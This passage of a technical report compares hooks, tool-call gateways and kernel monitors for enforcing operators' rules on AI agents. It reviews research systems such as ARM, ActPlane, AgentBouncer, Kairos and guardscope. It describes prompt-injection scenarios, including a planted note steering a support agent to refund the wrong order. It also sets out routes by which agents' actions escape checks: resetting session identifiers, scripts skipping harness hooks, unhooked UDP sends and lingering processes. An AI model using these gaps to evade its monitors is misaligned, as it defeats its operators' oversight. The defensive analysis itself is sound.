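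Microsoft supports the design with an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. When the model had only written instructions about what to avoid, more than a quarter of the adversarial prompts succeeded. That is a good reason to have a program check the calls, but it is little evidence of where the program should run, because Microsoft compared the toolkit's approach with written instructions and not with hooks.

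In April the toolkit checked each call separately. Microsoft said the toolkit did not yet connect permitted calls that together do harm, which the support agent's mail rule requires. The toolkit also comes with adapters for more than twenty frameworks, so a team that adopts it may still have to do some of the work of integrating each framework separately, which a plain MCP gateway avoids.

### ARM's four layers

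*Causality Laundering* describes a research proxy called ARM ("Agentic Reference Monitor"), which passes each call through four layers in a fixed order and forwards it only if all four allow it. The code that does this is about 910 lines of Python, which fits Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse.

| Layer | What it refuses |
| :- | :- |
| Hard boundaries | Text arguments over 10,000 characters, protected file paths, text that resembles a credential, more than 100 calls to one tool in a session, tools whose input format has changed since their first use |
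| Provenance graph | Calls that depend on untrusted data, or that follow a refused call |
| Rules derived from the tool's input format | For example, over 50 characters in an optional text field, or over 100 in a field with a name like "note" |
| Operator's rules | Tools, values or numbers of calls outside the permissions fixed for the session |

ARM's unusual feature is its graph, which records each call, the data it returned and the separate fields of that data. A call gets the lowest trust level of anything it depends on, however many steps back. ARM also links a refused call to the next one, because the refusal may have given the model information.

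One of the paper's three test attacks begins with an untrusted email requesting a wire transfer. The agent passes the email's text through a formatting tool and then tries to send the result to the finance department. A simpler check, which tests only whether the text appeared earlier in the session, allows the message. ARM traces the text back to the email and blocks the message. In another test, ARM blocks a message to an untrusted email address taken from a contact record whose name field is trusted. For the support agent, tracking trust by field would let the company trust the order number in a customer record but not the note beside it.

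This seems to give a gateway the history it lacks when it receives "B-2210" as a bare string, but the published algorithm takes the links between earlier data and the new call as an input. In a real session, the model reads the data and writes the arguments, and some component has to work out which data it used. The paper's hand-built scenarios show that when the graph has the right links, it catches attacks that a flat history misses. They don't test the step of finding those links, and the paper reports no benchmark-scale runs with a frontier model choosing the calls.

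### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A gateway can also hide tools from the agent. When an agent requests its list of tools, AgentCore's gateway leaves out any tool whose calls the rules would refuse whatever the arguments. If none of the gateway's rules permits refunds, the refund tool isn't on the list, so the model won't make plans that depend on it or waste turns on calls that are bound to fail.

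AWS claims more than this, saying that the agent cannot try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. But a planted note or a script can contain the tool's name. The agent may also have an old tool list, since clients can keep a copy for a period set by the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Baran makes the more careful claim that hiding tools reduces what the model attempts, while the check on each call is what stops an action.

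Hiding tools is also too coarse for the support agent's rules. The gateway should refuse or allow a refund depending on the amount, and the agent is still allowed to email company addresses after a look-up, so both tools have to stay on the list. If a proxy does remove tools, Baran advises logging the removal, because the application gets a normal response and may not detect that anything is missing.

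### The support agent's rules in a gateway

The $100 limit needs a Dogwood rule. It can follow the pattern for a cumulative budget in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, which comes to this in plain terms:

```
total = sum of the amounts in this session's refund requests
        over the last 24 hours, the current one included

if total > 100:  forbid the refund
```

The earlier $60 and the new $50 make $110, so the gateway refuses the new refund. It records refused calls as errors, not as requests, so the $50 doesn't count toward later totals and a $40 refund can then go through. Because the gateway refuses calls by default, the company also needs a "permit" rule for refunds, which can also require a positive amount.

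The mail rule similarly forbids mail to outside addresses if the session's history contains a look-up. AWS describes the same pattern for a healthcare agent, which is not allowed to send outside notifications once it has read a patient's chart.

Both rules depend on a session identifier that the gateway doesn't create, so the application has to send it with every request. A gateway with rules of this type rejects calls that lack an identifier, but an attacker can send a new one to start a session with an empty history. AWS warns that a limit of this kind doesn't protect against a caller who controls the identifier. If the harness chooses the identifier, a script with access to the harness's token could start a new session after every $100.

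The company can avoid this by having another program choose the identifier. In AWS's design, the customer-facing application sends the conversation through a gateway to the agent, which runs on AgentCore's hosting service. The gateway puts the session identifier and the user's identity into a signed token. AgentCore passes the token on with the agent's tool calls, and the agent's code cannot alter it, so the agent stays in the session the application chose. This works only within one AWS account and Region, and any other component on the route has to forward the token.

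### Isolated requests and session state

Critics of gateways object that a gateway receives isolated requests, without the context that would show their purpose. The July 2026 version of MCP strengthens this objection because, as Google explains, it removed the opening handshake and the protocol's own session header, so each request is self-contained. This makes it easier to spread traffic across many servers, but a gateway that needs a session's history now has to get the session identifier from the application.

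With an identifier, a gateway can enforce more than single-call limits. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists running totals, required approvals and limits on how often a tool runs. A rule can also compare a new argument with an earlier result. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier balance check returned, which stops it from using an account number the model made up.

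This stops working with the planted note, which tells the agent to refund order B-2210 when the customer wrote about A-1093. Suppose the company permits refunds only for orders that the agent has looked up. The misled model can look up B-2210 and then refund it, and both calls satisfy the rules. The history shows that the agent took the steps in the right sequence, but it doesn't include what the customer asked for.

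The user's token can supply part of the missing information. If it carries a customer number, a rule or the refund tool can reject refunds for other customers' orders. If both orders belong to this customer, only the customer's message distinguishes them, so the gateway has to receive that message too.

| Rule | What the gateway needs besides the call | Who can supply it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No single refund above $100 | Nothing | |
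| Refunds of at most $100 per session | Session identifier and earlier refunds | Application and the gateway's own history |
| No outside mail after a look-up | Session identifier and earlier look-ups | Application and the gateway's own history |
| Refunds only for this customer's orders | Customer's identity and the order's owner | Signed token and the order database |
| Refunds only for the order the customer named | Customer's message | Harness or customer-facing application |

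ARM relies on whoever integrates it to provide the user's messages along with the call history. If the harness sends them, the gateway has to trust the harness, and a program that controls the harness could add B-2210 to the message. The draft MCP extension that Baran describes treats everything the client declares as untrusted, except the user's verified identity, and bars policies from granting privileges based on those untrusted declarations. The customer-facing application would be a safer source of the user's messages, because it receives them before the agent does.

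Gateways may get better information about which agent is calling. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that in December AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. A gateway that used it could tell the billing sub-agent from the one that summarises records without relying on the harness.

AgentCore accepts one policy session identifier per request, so the refund limit and the mail rule have to share a session. If the company uses a new identifier for each conversation, a customer can open a second chat and get another $100 in refunds. If it uses one identifier per customer, the refund total carries over, but so does the ban on outside mail, and a look-up in the morning blocks an unrelated message in the afternoon. Updating a history rule also resets the total, because AWS ends the open sessions and the new ones start with no history.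 An agent that had already refunded $60 could then refund another $100.

Dogwood's rules also lack the proofs that were a reason for choosing Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) notes that Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions on history. The company could still use those tools to check a Cedar rule about who may issue refunds, but it would have to test the $100 session limit with sample calls.

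## The case for enforcement in the operating system

A hook and a gateway both check tool calls, so neither can check what a program does once a permitted call has started it. The operating system's kernel can, because any program, whether the agent wrote it or downloaded it, has to make system calls to use files, other programs or the network.

### How a kernel check works

The program waits while the kernel handles a system call. On Linux, the kernel code behind many system calls contains fixed points called Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, where the kernel runs any security checks an administrator has installed. SELinux and AppArmor, two established access-control systems, use these hooks.

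Newer tools reach the hooks through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel without changing its source code. The kernel verifies each program's memory accesses before accepting it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, privileged users can attach these programs to the LSM hooks to impose system-wide rules.

Suppose a rule forbids an agent to delete anything under /data, and a script that the agent started tries to delete /data/orders.db.

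1. The script makes the system call for deleting a file.
2. The kernel finds the file and, before deleting it, reaches the hook for deletions.
3. The eBPF program attached to that hook runs. It looks up the process and the file in tables that it keeps in the kernel's memory.
4. If the program returns 0, the kernel goes on with the deletion. If it returns an error value, the kernel abandons the deletion and passes the error to the script.

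The usual error is EPERM, "operation not permitted". The file is still there, and the script gets no reason for the refusal. Other hooks work the same way. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* gives an example of a program that blocks the creation of a socket, the object a process needs for network traffic.

### Lessons from system-call interposition

Researchers were already checking programs at this level in the 1990s, under the name "system-call interposition". Janus, from 1996, confined the helper programs that a web browser started. MIT's lecture notes *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) give the example of ghostscript, a viewer for PostScript documents, which let a document read and write other files and start processes.

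Some early tools checked system calls in the C library, whose wrapper functions most Unix programs use to make them. Jain and Sekar, in *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, considered this approach easy to build and very efficient but unsuitable for security, because a program can skip the library and make system calls directly. A hook in an agent harness has much the same weakness when the agent runs a script, because the script can make system calls without going through the hook.

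Intercepting the system calls themselves closes that gap but brings other difficulties. After several rounds of building such a tool, Garfinkel warned in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) that a developer who overlooks the pitfalls can end up with a tool that is easy to circumvent. For example, a symbolic link makes one file name lead to a different file, so the tool may approve a name without approving the file that the kernel opens. Systrace, another tool of the period, dealt with this by converting names to a standard form and replacing the program's arguments. Timing is also a problem. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson attacked Systrace and two similar tools by exploiting concurrency between the check and the rest of the system.

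An LSM hook avoids much of the trouble with names because it runs inside the kernel and can check the file that the kernel is about to use. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a kernel monitor for agents that identifies each protected file by the kernel's device and file numbers. In the paper's tests, neither linking to a file nor renaming it got around a rule.

### What happens after a tool call is allowed

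*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a test that shows why checking tool calls may not be enough. A programming agent had a tool called "validate_patch", which checked that a code change was well formed, as it was supposed to, but also deleted /etc/gshadow, a system file that holds group passwords. The agent's request was harmless and the tool's output was as expected, so there was no sign of an attack in the session. A defence that compared each tool call with a plan let the call through, and the deletion was visible only in the system call.

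A hook can miss a forbidden action even when the tool isn't malicious. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing "git commit" and runs it later. A hook that forbids commits receives only the request to run the script. It could read the script first, but the script might start a compiled program or download another script. In all these cases, the kernel still has to start a program and write files for the commit to happen.

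This argument applies strongly to agents that run code on the machine, as programming agents routinely do, but it matters little for the support agent unless the company gives it a shell.

### The support agent's rules in the kernel

Suppose the server with the support agent's three tools runs on the same machine as the harness. It reaches the customer database, the payment provider and the mail service over encrypted web connections. As before, the agent has refunded $60 and now requests another $50. The kernel receives roughly this:

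```
connect   198.51.100.7, port 443
send      encrypted bytes
receive   encrypted bytes
```

A permitted refund of $40 would look the same. The kernel can't even count refunds, because the tool server may send several requests over one connection.

| What the agent does | What the kernel receives |
| :- | :- |
| Looks up a customer record | Connection to the database, encrypted bytes |
| Refunds $40 or $50 | Connection to the payment provider, encrypted bytes |
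| Mails a colleague or a private address | Connection to the mail service, encrypted bytes |
| Runs a script that sends mail directly | Start of a program, connection to another address |
| Deletes a local file | Deletion, with the file's path |

The operating system does only slightly better with the mail rule. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for system calls, under which an agent that has read a sensitive file may no longer write to an outgoing connection. The kernel could enforce this if the customer records were local files. But the rule would block refunds as well as mail, and would cut the agent off from a model hosted by an outside provider. The company could make an exception for the mail service's address, but the agent could then mail anybody.

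The kernel is much more useful if the company also gives the agent a shell. The kernel can then block connections from every program except the harness and the tool server, which stops a script from contacting an outside mail server directly. But it can't distinguish the tool server's messages to colleagues from those to strangers.

This difference between what a policy refers to and the events a monitor can observe is called the semantic gap. Three designs from 2026 are meant to narrow it in different ways.

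### ActPlane: the agent writes the rules

ActPlane has the agent translate general instructions into precise rules, which the kernel then enforces. An instruction such as "run the tests before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that about 74% of the rules about observable system activity depended on details of the project or the current task. The agent has usually read the project, so it is well placed to supply those details.

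For a project written in Python, the rule could look like this, adapted from one of their examples:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule commit-needs-tests:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest before committing."
```

The first line attaches the label AGENT to any process that runs the program "claude". Any process that a labelled process starts inherits the label. The rule stops a labelled process from committing code unless pytest, a program that runs tests, has finished successfully (with exit code 0) since the last change to a Python file.

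| Event | May the agent commit afterwards? |
| :- | :- |
| The agent edits app.py | No |
| It runs pytest, and a test fails | No |
| It corrects app.py, and pytest exits with 0 | Yes |
| It edits util.py | No |
| It starts a script that runs "git commit" | No, and the kernel kills the git process |

A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses an operation before it happens, and the process can try something else. "Kill" ends the process just after the operation. "Notify" lets the operation proceed and sends the agent a message. In this example, the operation is the start of git, so the rule works only if the kill arrives before git finishes the commit.

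The kernel enforces the rule as written, which may be less than the project wanted. Running pytest on a single file would satisfy this rule. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that a custom Git client would escape a rule that matches the command "git", although its file and network operations would still reach the kernel. A model translated all 607 of the study's enforceable rules into code that compiled, with at most one retry each, but code that compiles can still misstate the intended rule.

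#### Labels on processes and files

Labels can also record where data has been. ActPlane stores the labels of each process, file and network endpoint as a row of 64 bits and combines two rows with a bitwise OR, which keeps every label that either of them has:

```
a process reads a file:    labels(process) = labels(process) OR labels(file)
a process writes a file:   labels(file)    = labels(file) OR labels(process)
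```

Suppose a file called .env contains passwords and has the label SECRET, and a rule forbids any process with that label from connecting to an outside address. A script reads .env and copies it to notes.txt, so both the script and notes.txt acquire the label. A second program that reads notes.txt also acquires the label, so the kernel blocks it from connecting. A rule that protected only the name ".env" would not have blocked the second program, because it never opened .env.

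Like the labels in FIDES, these labels also restrict harmless work, because a program that has read .env passes the SECRET label to everything it writes. Labels only accumulate, so the problem can grow during a long session, though whoever writes a rule can clear its labels within the part of the system the rule governs.

A process could also connect to an outside server first, read the secret afterwards and send it over the connection that is already open. Cui and colleagues found that the version of ActPlane they tested had no check at the moment of sending. ContractWarden has one, so it can block the transfer.

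#### Policy domains and messages

Letting an agent write rules raises the question of whether it could weaken the operator's rules. ActPlane prevents this with policy domains. Each domain covers a process and the processes it starts, and its policy consists of everything in the parent domain's policy plus its own additions:

```
policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)
```

A privileged program loads the operator's rules before the agent starts. The agent can later add rules, for example to confine a sub-agent to one directory, but a checker inside the kernel rejects any addition that would remove or weaken an inherited rule, and any new label that would satisfy an exception in one of the operator's rules. An attacker who controls the agent could make it write useless rules for itself, but the operator's rules would still apply. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the agent's own rules as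 a way to help it avoid mistakes, and base their security claims only on the operator's rules.

The kernel relies on the harness to deliver its messages to the model. When a rule matches, the kernel reports the rule's number to an ordinary program, which looks up the text after "because" and writes it to a file. A hook in the harness then passes the text on. The refusal doesn't depend on this hook, but without it the agent would get only an error number or a killed process. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, ActPlane handled about three times as many violations correctly with messages as without them. Its checks added at most 8.4% to running time.

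### AgentBouncer: a model judges unfamiliar system calls

Joos and Pradel doubt that fixed rules can cover open-ended programming work. For example, an agent needs to add a line to .bashrc, a file of commands that runs when a user opens a shell, if the user wants a directory added to the search path, but the same edit is suspicious if the user asked for a change to a README file. AgentBouncer therefore lets a language model, which they call the arbiter, decide about system calls that simpler checks have not settled.

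AgentBouncer intercepts system calls with seccomp, a Linux filter that can pass a call to an ordinary program and make the caller wait for the answer. It then goes through four steps.

1. It checks whether the arbiter has already decided about the same request during this task.
2. It checks a list of 60 patterns that are always permitted, such as running the system's standard programs.
3. It checks whether the arbiter has approved a whole directory that contains the file.
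4. If none of these applies, it asks the arbiter.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the requested operation. It assesses whether the operation is necessary and whether it is safe. Its instructions are to refuse any unsafe operation, and to require more certainty that an operation is safe the less necessary it seems. After the tool finishes, the harness notes any refusals in the output that the model reads.

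The first three steps make the design practical by leaving few decisions to the arbiter. On average, a task without an attack required 28,167 decisions, and the arbiter made about 8 of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every request to the arbiter would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13 per task.

The arbiter could not tell from system calls alone whether an agent was installing a package or sending stolen data to an attacker, because both look like a connection to some address on port 443. AgentBouncer therefore blocks every outside connection except those that go through its own proxy, which decrypts web requests and shows the arbiter the full address and contents.

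Joos and Pradel tested the system with 340 attacks on a programming agent, combining 85 harmful goals with four delivery methods: instructions planted in the task, a malicious tool, a planted script, and a repository whose code attacked the machine when the agent ran or imported it. They also ran three other systems for comparison. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to tool calls, Drift compares calls with a plan, and AgentSentinel monitors system events but reacts only after they occur.

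| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Drift | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

The last row supports the case for the arbiter. Refusing everything outside the list stopped every attack, but it also stopped the agent from editing the project. AgentSentinel reacted too late in 24 attacks, killing the responsible process after the damage was complete. ActPlane's "kill" effect could also act too late when a single operation does the harm.

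Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer involved steps that weren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The arbiter also doesn't receive the text a program writes to a file, and 5 of 20 attempts to put malicious code into .bashrc succeeded. Attacks that planted instructions in the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others. The arbiter reads the same task description as the agent, so an attacker who can change that description has some influence over both.

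AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to an average task. It also relies on the harness to report when each tool call starts and why the model made it. Joos and Pradel assume the attacker hasn't modified the harness.

For the support agent, the proxy would recover the refund amount that encryption hides from the kernel. But AgentBouncer was built to protect a developer's machine, and it doesn't keep the running total that the $100 limit requires. If the agent sent an identical refund request twice, AgentBouncer would reuse its stored decision and approve the second one without consulting the arbiter.

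### Kairos: holding an effect until more is known

*Kairos* addresses cases where nobody could judge an operation correctly when it happens. For example, an agent is setting up a software project, and a web guide tells it to install a script that Git will run before each commit. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing would obstruct ordinary work, but this one will try to send the user's private key to an attacker.

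Kairos runs the whole agent, including the harness, in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The monitor sits outside on the host and checks the file changes and network requests that cross the boundary. It can release each one, refuse it or defer the decision. In this example, it defers the decision on the new script and stores it in a temporary layer that only the agent can read. The agent continues and makes a commit, the script runs, and the monitor refuses the script's attempt to send the key. That attempt is the evidence the monitor lacked earlier, so it discards the script before it reaches the user's real project.

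Network requests are harder to hold because the agent may need the reply. For a request that changes something on a server, Kairos can give the agent a stand-in reply and send the real request later. When the agent requests a page, the monitor has to decide immediately whether to allow it.

The operator's policy settles most cases. It names the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. The monitor releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a web address or a recipient, match values from a trusted source and the policy allows the data to go to its destination. It sends the other cases to what *Kairos* calls an oracle, by default a language model that reads the user's task and the record of events. The oracle can't override a refusal by the policy.

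On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent using GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7%. When it was not under attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the monitor refused every doubtful effect instead of deferring it, security was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of these tasks. On AutoDojo, where the attacker rewrites its instructions to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the attacker's text in that document as the user's wishes.

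Holding effects made open-ended tasks harder to complete, because later steps often depended on an effect that the monitor was still holding. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent has to discover its next steps, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but under attack the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks, compared with a published figure of 55.5% for an undefended agent.

The benchmarks behind these figures simulate their tools in memory, so no files or network requests crossed the edge of a virtual machine. Instead, an adapter turned each tool call into an event, and the policy specified which argument named the destination and whether the tool's action was reversible. The real monitor would receive a file operation or a web request without those descriptions. The tests therefore support the method of deferring decisions, but they don't show how well it works across the semantic gap.

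*Kairos* acknowledges that rules about paths, destinations and data can express only some of the rules an operator could write about tools. They cannot express the refund limit, for example. The payment provider is a legitimate destination and the order number may come from a trusted source, but the second refund is still $10 too high. Kairos would have to leave that judgment to the oracle or to a check written specifically for refunds.

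## Which actions each check covers, and what combining checks adds

A company choosing between a hook, a gateway and a kernel monitor needs to know which of its agent's actions would go through each control. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to find out. It predicts from a control's source code which actions the control can check, then runs the control with a real harness and compares the control's records with what reached the kernel.

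### Fifteen routes to an effect

guardscope distinguishes 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. The familiar ones are calls to a tool server, which a harness can send over HTTP, over pipes to a server it has started, or over another local channel. A harness can also start ordinary programs, and these can open network connections of their own.

Other routes are easier to overlook. A program may keep running after the tool call that started it has returned. The agent may hand a job to the system's scheduler, which starts it hours later as a process unrelated to the harness. A helper program on the same machine may forward a request to the outside. Some harnesses, such as the programming agent Aider, act on the text of the model's reply without any tool call. MCP also carries requests other than tool calls, such as requests to read a resource, and a tool server can send requests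 back to the harness.

Toyoda and colleagues compare eight designs. One has no control, so every action escapes. Three use only a gateway. The simplest of these covers only tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP. The next adds forced egress, a network setting that refuses every outgoing connection except the one to the gateway, and the last also sends calls to local tool servers through the gateway. Three more check calls inside the harness. One uses the harness's permission rules, another combines those rules with a gateway, and the third uses a policy engine when a call is dispatched. These three get identical results, so they share a column here. The eighth design checks in the kernel.

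| Route | HTTP gateway | With forced egress | And local tool servers | In the harness | Kernel |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tool function that only changes the harness's memory | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the harness's own process | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program the harness starts | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Process that outlives its tool call | No | No | No | No | Yes |
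| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Local helper program | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server over pipes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server over another local channel | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
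| Job for a scheduler or other system service | No | No | No | No | Depends |
| Model output used without a tool call | No | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server to the harness | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Routes marked "yes" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

"Yes" means actions on the route pass an enforcement point. "Blocked" means something other than the policy check, such as a firewall, stops them. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the operator has connected the parts. For example, a check in the harness covers a sub-agent only if the sub-agent uses the same dispatcher or inherits the same settings.

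No design outside the kernel covers these five routes: the harness's own file and network operations, processes that keep running after their tool call ends, local helpers, scheduled jobs and requests from tool servers. Checks in the kernel miss only the tool functions that stay in the harness's memory, and they cover a scheduled job if a kernel hook observes it when it runs.

### How to read the counts

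The totals weight all 15 routes equally, but few agents use them all. The support agent has three tools on an HTTP server and no shell, so it acts almost entirely through the one route that a plain gateway covers, and the gateway's score of 1 out of 15 matters little. If the company adds a shell, the agent can start programs, open connections, leave processes running and schedule jobs, and the gateway's low score becomes a real problem.

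Checks marked "yes" can also differ greatly in what they receive. A gateway can read the amount of a refund and the kernel can't, yet both get a "yes" for HTTP tool calls. The same problem arises with programs that the harness starts. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes a policy layer for programming agents. The layer receives the command to run a malicious program but nothing about what the program then does, and guardscope would still count the start of that program as covered.

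Only four of the five routes probably escape the checks in a harness that declares its file operations as tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues count operations by the harness's own process as a route that no check in the harness covers, and they give Claude Code's tools for reading and writing files as an example. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's hooks run before those tools. Toyoda and colleagues are also inconsistent about this route, since they describe these operations as having no dispatch to inspect but elsewhere distinguish them from another route by the existence of a tool call.

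The researchers and two language models compiled the list in a discussion, proposing routes and reviewing each other's proposals. This is a reasonable way to find routes, but it can't show that there are only 15.

### The measured runs

Toyoda and colleagues tested the table with a fixed set of 15 actions. Seven are tool calls made over HTTP or pipes. The other eight happen without a tool call. Two of these send data directly to the network, and each of the other six starts a process, writes a file or accesses a credential. Together, the 15 actions use four of the 15 routes.

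Each run goes through the same steps.

1. guardscope starts the deployment and sends one action that the policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would look like one that had missed everything.
2. It replays the 15 actions through the harness. No model takes part, so every design faces the same actions.
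3. Meanwhile Tracee, an eBPF sensor, records what reaches the machine's kernel.
4. guardscope compares the two sets of records. If Tracee observed an action that the control has no decision for, the action bypassed the control. A refusal counts only if Tracee found no trace of the action.

The researchers ran all eight designs with a harness called Pi. They used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for the gateway and ActPlane for the kernel.

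| Design | 7 tool calls | 2 direct network actions | 6 process, file and credential actions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| HTTP gateway | Checked those over HTTP | Missed both | Missed all |
| With forced egress | Checked those over HTTP | Network setting blocked both | Missed all |
| And local tool servers | Checked all | Network setting blocked both | Missed all |
| In the harness (three designs) | Checked all | Missed both | Missed all |
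| Kernel, with ActPlane | Missed all | Checked one | Checked all |

The results outside the kernel match the table of routes. They seem to depend more on the design than on the harness, since the plain gateway got the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw. The table has a "yes" for programs that the harness starts, but checks in the harness missed the process starts in this workload because these happen without a tool call.

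The entries for the other 11 routes, including every one marked "depends", are based on reasoning alone. The runs also don't measure whether a control decides correctly. A gateway whose policy allowed refunds of any size would get the same coverage score as one that applied the $100 limit. Because guardscope replays a script, the runs can't show whether a model would look for another route after a refusal.

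### A position in the kernel and the hooks installed there

The kernel results look much worse than the kernel column in the first table. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one process as it started. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, even though that column has "yes" for tool servers over HTTP and over pipes.

The table describes what a monitor in the kernel could check if it had a hook at every relevant point. An actual monitor checks only at the hooks where its developers have attached a program, so installing one in the kernel doesn't put every operation under its control.

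Zheng and colleagues claim only that ActPlane checks "every event delivered to a configured hook", which leaves open how many events have one. Its hooks cover starting a program, opening, reading, writing and deleting files, connecting to a network address, and creating and ending processes. The direct network action it missed was a UDP send. UDP lets a program send a packet without connecting first, so a hook on connecting can miss the send. Toyoda and colleagues attribute the miss to a documented gap in ActPlane's hooks, not to its position in the kernel.

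The test machine may also have limited ActPlane's score. ActPlane needs LSM hooks to block operations; with tracepoints, it can only observe them and kill processes. In guardscope's run it loaded in tracepoint mode, and it failed to load on two other kernel versions. A different version might do better, so 7 out of 15 is a result for one product on one machine.

Toyoda and colleagues still consider the run consistent with their table, because they treat the kernel column as an upper limit. That is fair in theory, but a company that buys a kernel monitor gets only the hooks included with it, and should ask which ones those are.

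### What forced egress changes

A gateway can't force an agent to send its traffic through it. Operators of ordinary web services already had this problem before agents came into use. The *Egress Gateways* page in the documentation for Istio, a system that manages traffic between services, explains that programs normally reach its gateway through a local proxy. An attacker who bypasses the proxy can contact outside services directly, and Istio can't securely prevent this. Preventing it requires something outside Istio, such as a firewall that rejects all traffic not coming from the gateway. Solo.io's documentation page *Egress gateway* likewise recommends combining the gateway with a network policy that blocks all outgoing traffic.

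Suppose the company gives the support agent a shell and runs it in a container that can connect only to the gateway. A script that tries to reach the payment provider gets a connection error. The script can still contact the gateway, but it has to make a tool call there, and the refund rule applies to that call. For services that require a key, the company could achieve much the same by keeping the keys in the gateway. Forced egress also works for services that don't require one.

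In guardscope's runs, this setting stopped both direct network actions, and Tracee confirmed that neither took effect. The gateway still checks only one route, however, because the network setting doesn't evaluate the company's rules. It refuses a direct connection whether the purpose is a harmless package download or a theft of customer records, so downloads work only if the operator sends them through the gateway too.

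Forced egress doesn't affect local actions. The script can still delete files or start other programs, and the six process, file and credential actions still went ahead in the runs with forced egress. Calls to tool servers on the agent's own machine also go unchecked until the operator routes them through the gateway.

A real agent also has to reach its model, which a replay without a model doesn't test. If the model runs elsewhere, the operator must either send the model traffic through the gateway or open an exception in the network setting, and a script in the same container might also be able to use that exception.

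### AARM's ratings against the measurements

Errico compares four positions in the AARM specification. The fourth is the hook that he wants vendors of hosted agents to provide.

| | Gateway | Inside the harness | Kernel | Vendor's hook |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What the operator must control | Network | Agent's code | Host machine | Only the policy |
| Resistance to bypass | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on vendor |
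| Understanding of the action | High | Very high | Low | Depends on vendor |
| Context from the session | Limited | Full | None | Depends on vendor |
| Effort to integrate | Low | Medium | None | Low, if available |
| Added delay | Medium | Low | Very low | Medium |
| Meets AARM on its own | Yes | Yes | No | If the hook is good enough |

These are Errico's judgments, and the specification reports no measurements to support them, but they may still influence what companies buy. Errico developed AARM at Vanta, a compliance company, which gave it to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in April 2026. The Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page lists him as a co-chair of the group that now develops it.

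The row on bypass is the only one guardscope can test, and it only partly fits the results. Errico rates a gateway's resistance to bypass as high if the network sends all tool traffic through it. A plain gateway, without forced egress, doesn't meet this condition, and in the runs it recorded only the HTTP tool calls. Even when the condition is met, Errico lists local files and shell commands among the things a gateway doesn't cover. An agent with a shell can therefore delete a file without bypassing the gateway, because file deletions never go through it.

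"Resistance to bypass" is therefore separate from coverage. A gateway with forced egress is hard for the agent to bypass when it issues a remote refund, but the gateway checks few kinds of action. A check inside the harness covers more kinds, and Errico says it can cover any tool if developers integrate it properly. It is easier to bypass, because code without the hook can call the tools directly. He also lists tools that developers add after the original integration as a gap. A company that read only the bypass row would choose the gateway, which is the better choice for the support agent with its three remote tools but not for a programming agent that works mostly on local files.

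Errico reasons that every system call from the agent's process passes through eBPF hooks in the kernel, so avoiding them would take an attack on the kernel itself or a process outside the monitored environment. In the ActPlane run, however, the UDP packet left the machine through an operation that had no hook, without any attack on the kernel, so Errico's claim does not hold in general.

Nobody has tested the vendor column this way. A customer who can't inspect the vendor's machines can't install a sensor there either, so a comparison like guardscope's would need the vendor's cooperation.

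### Monitors in tandem

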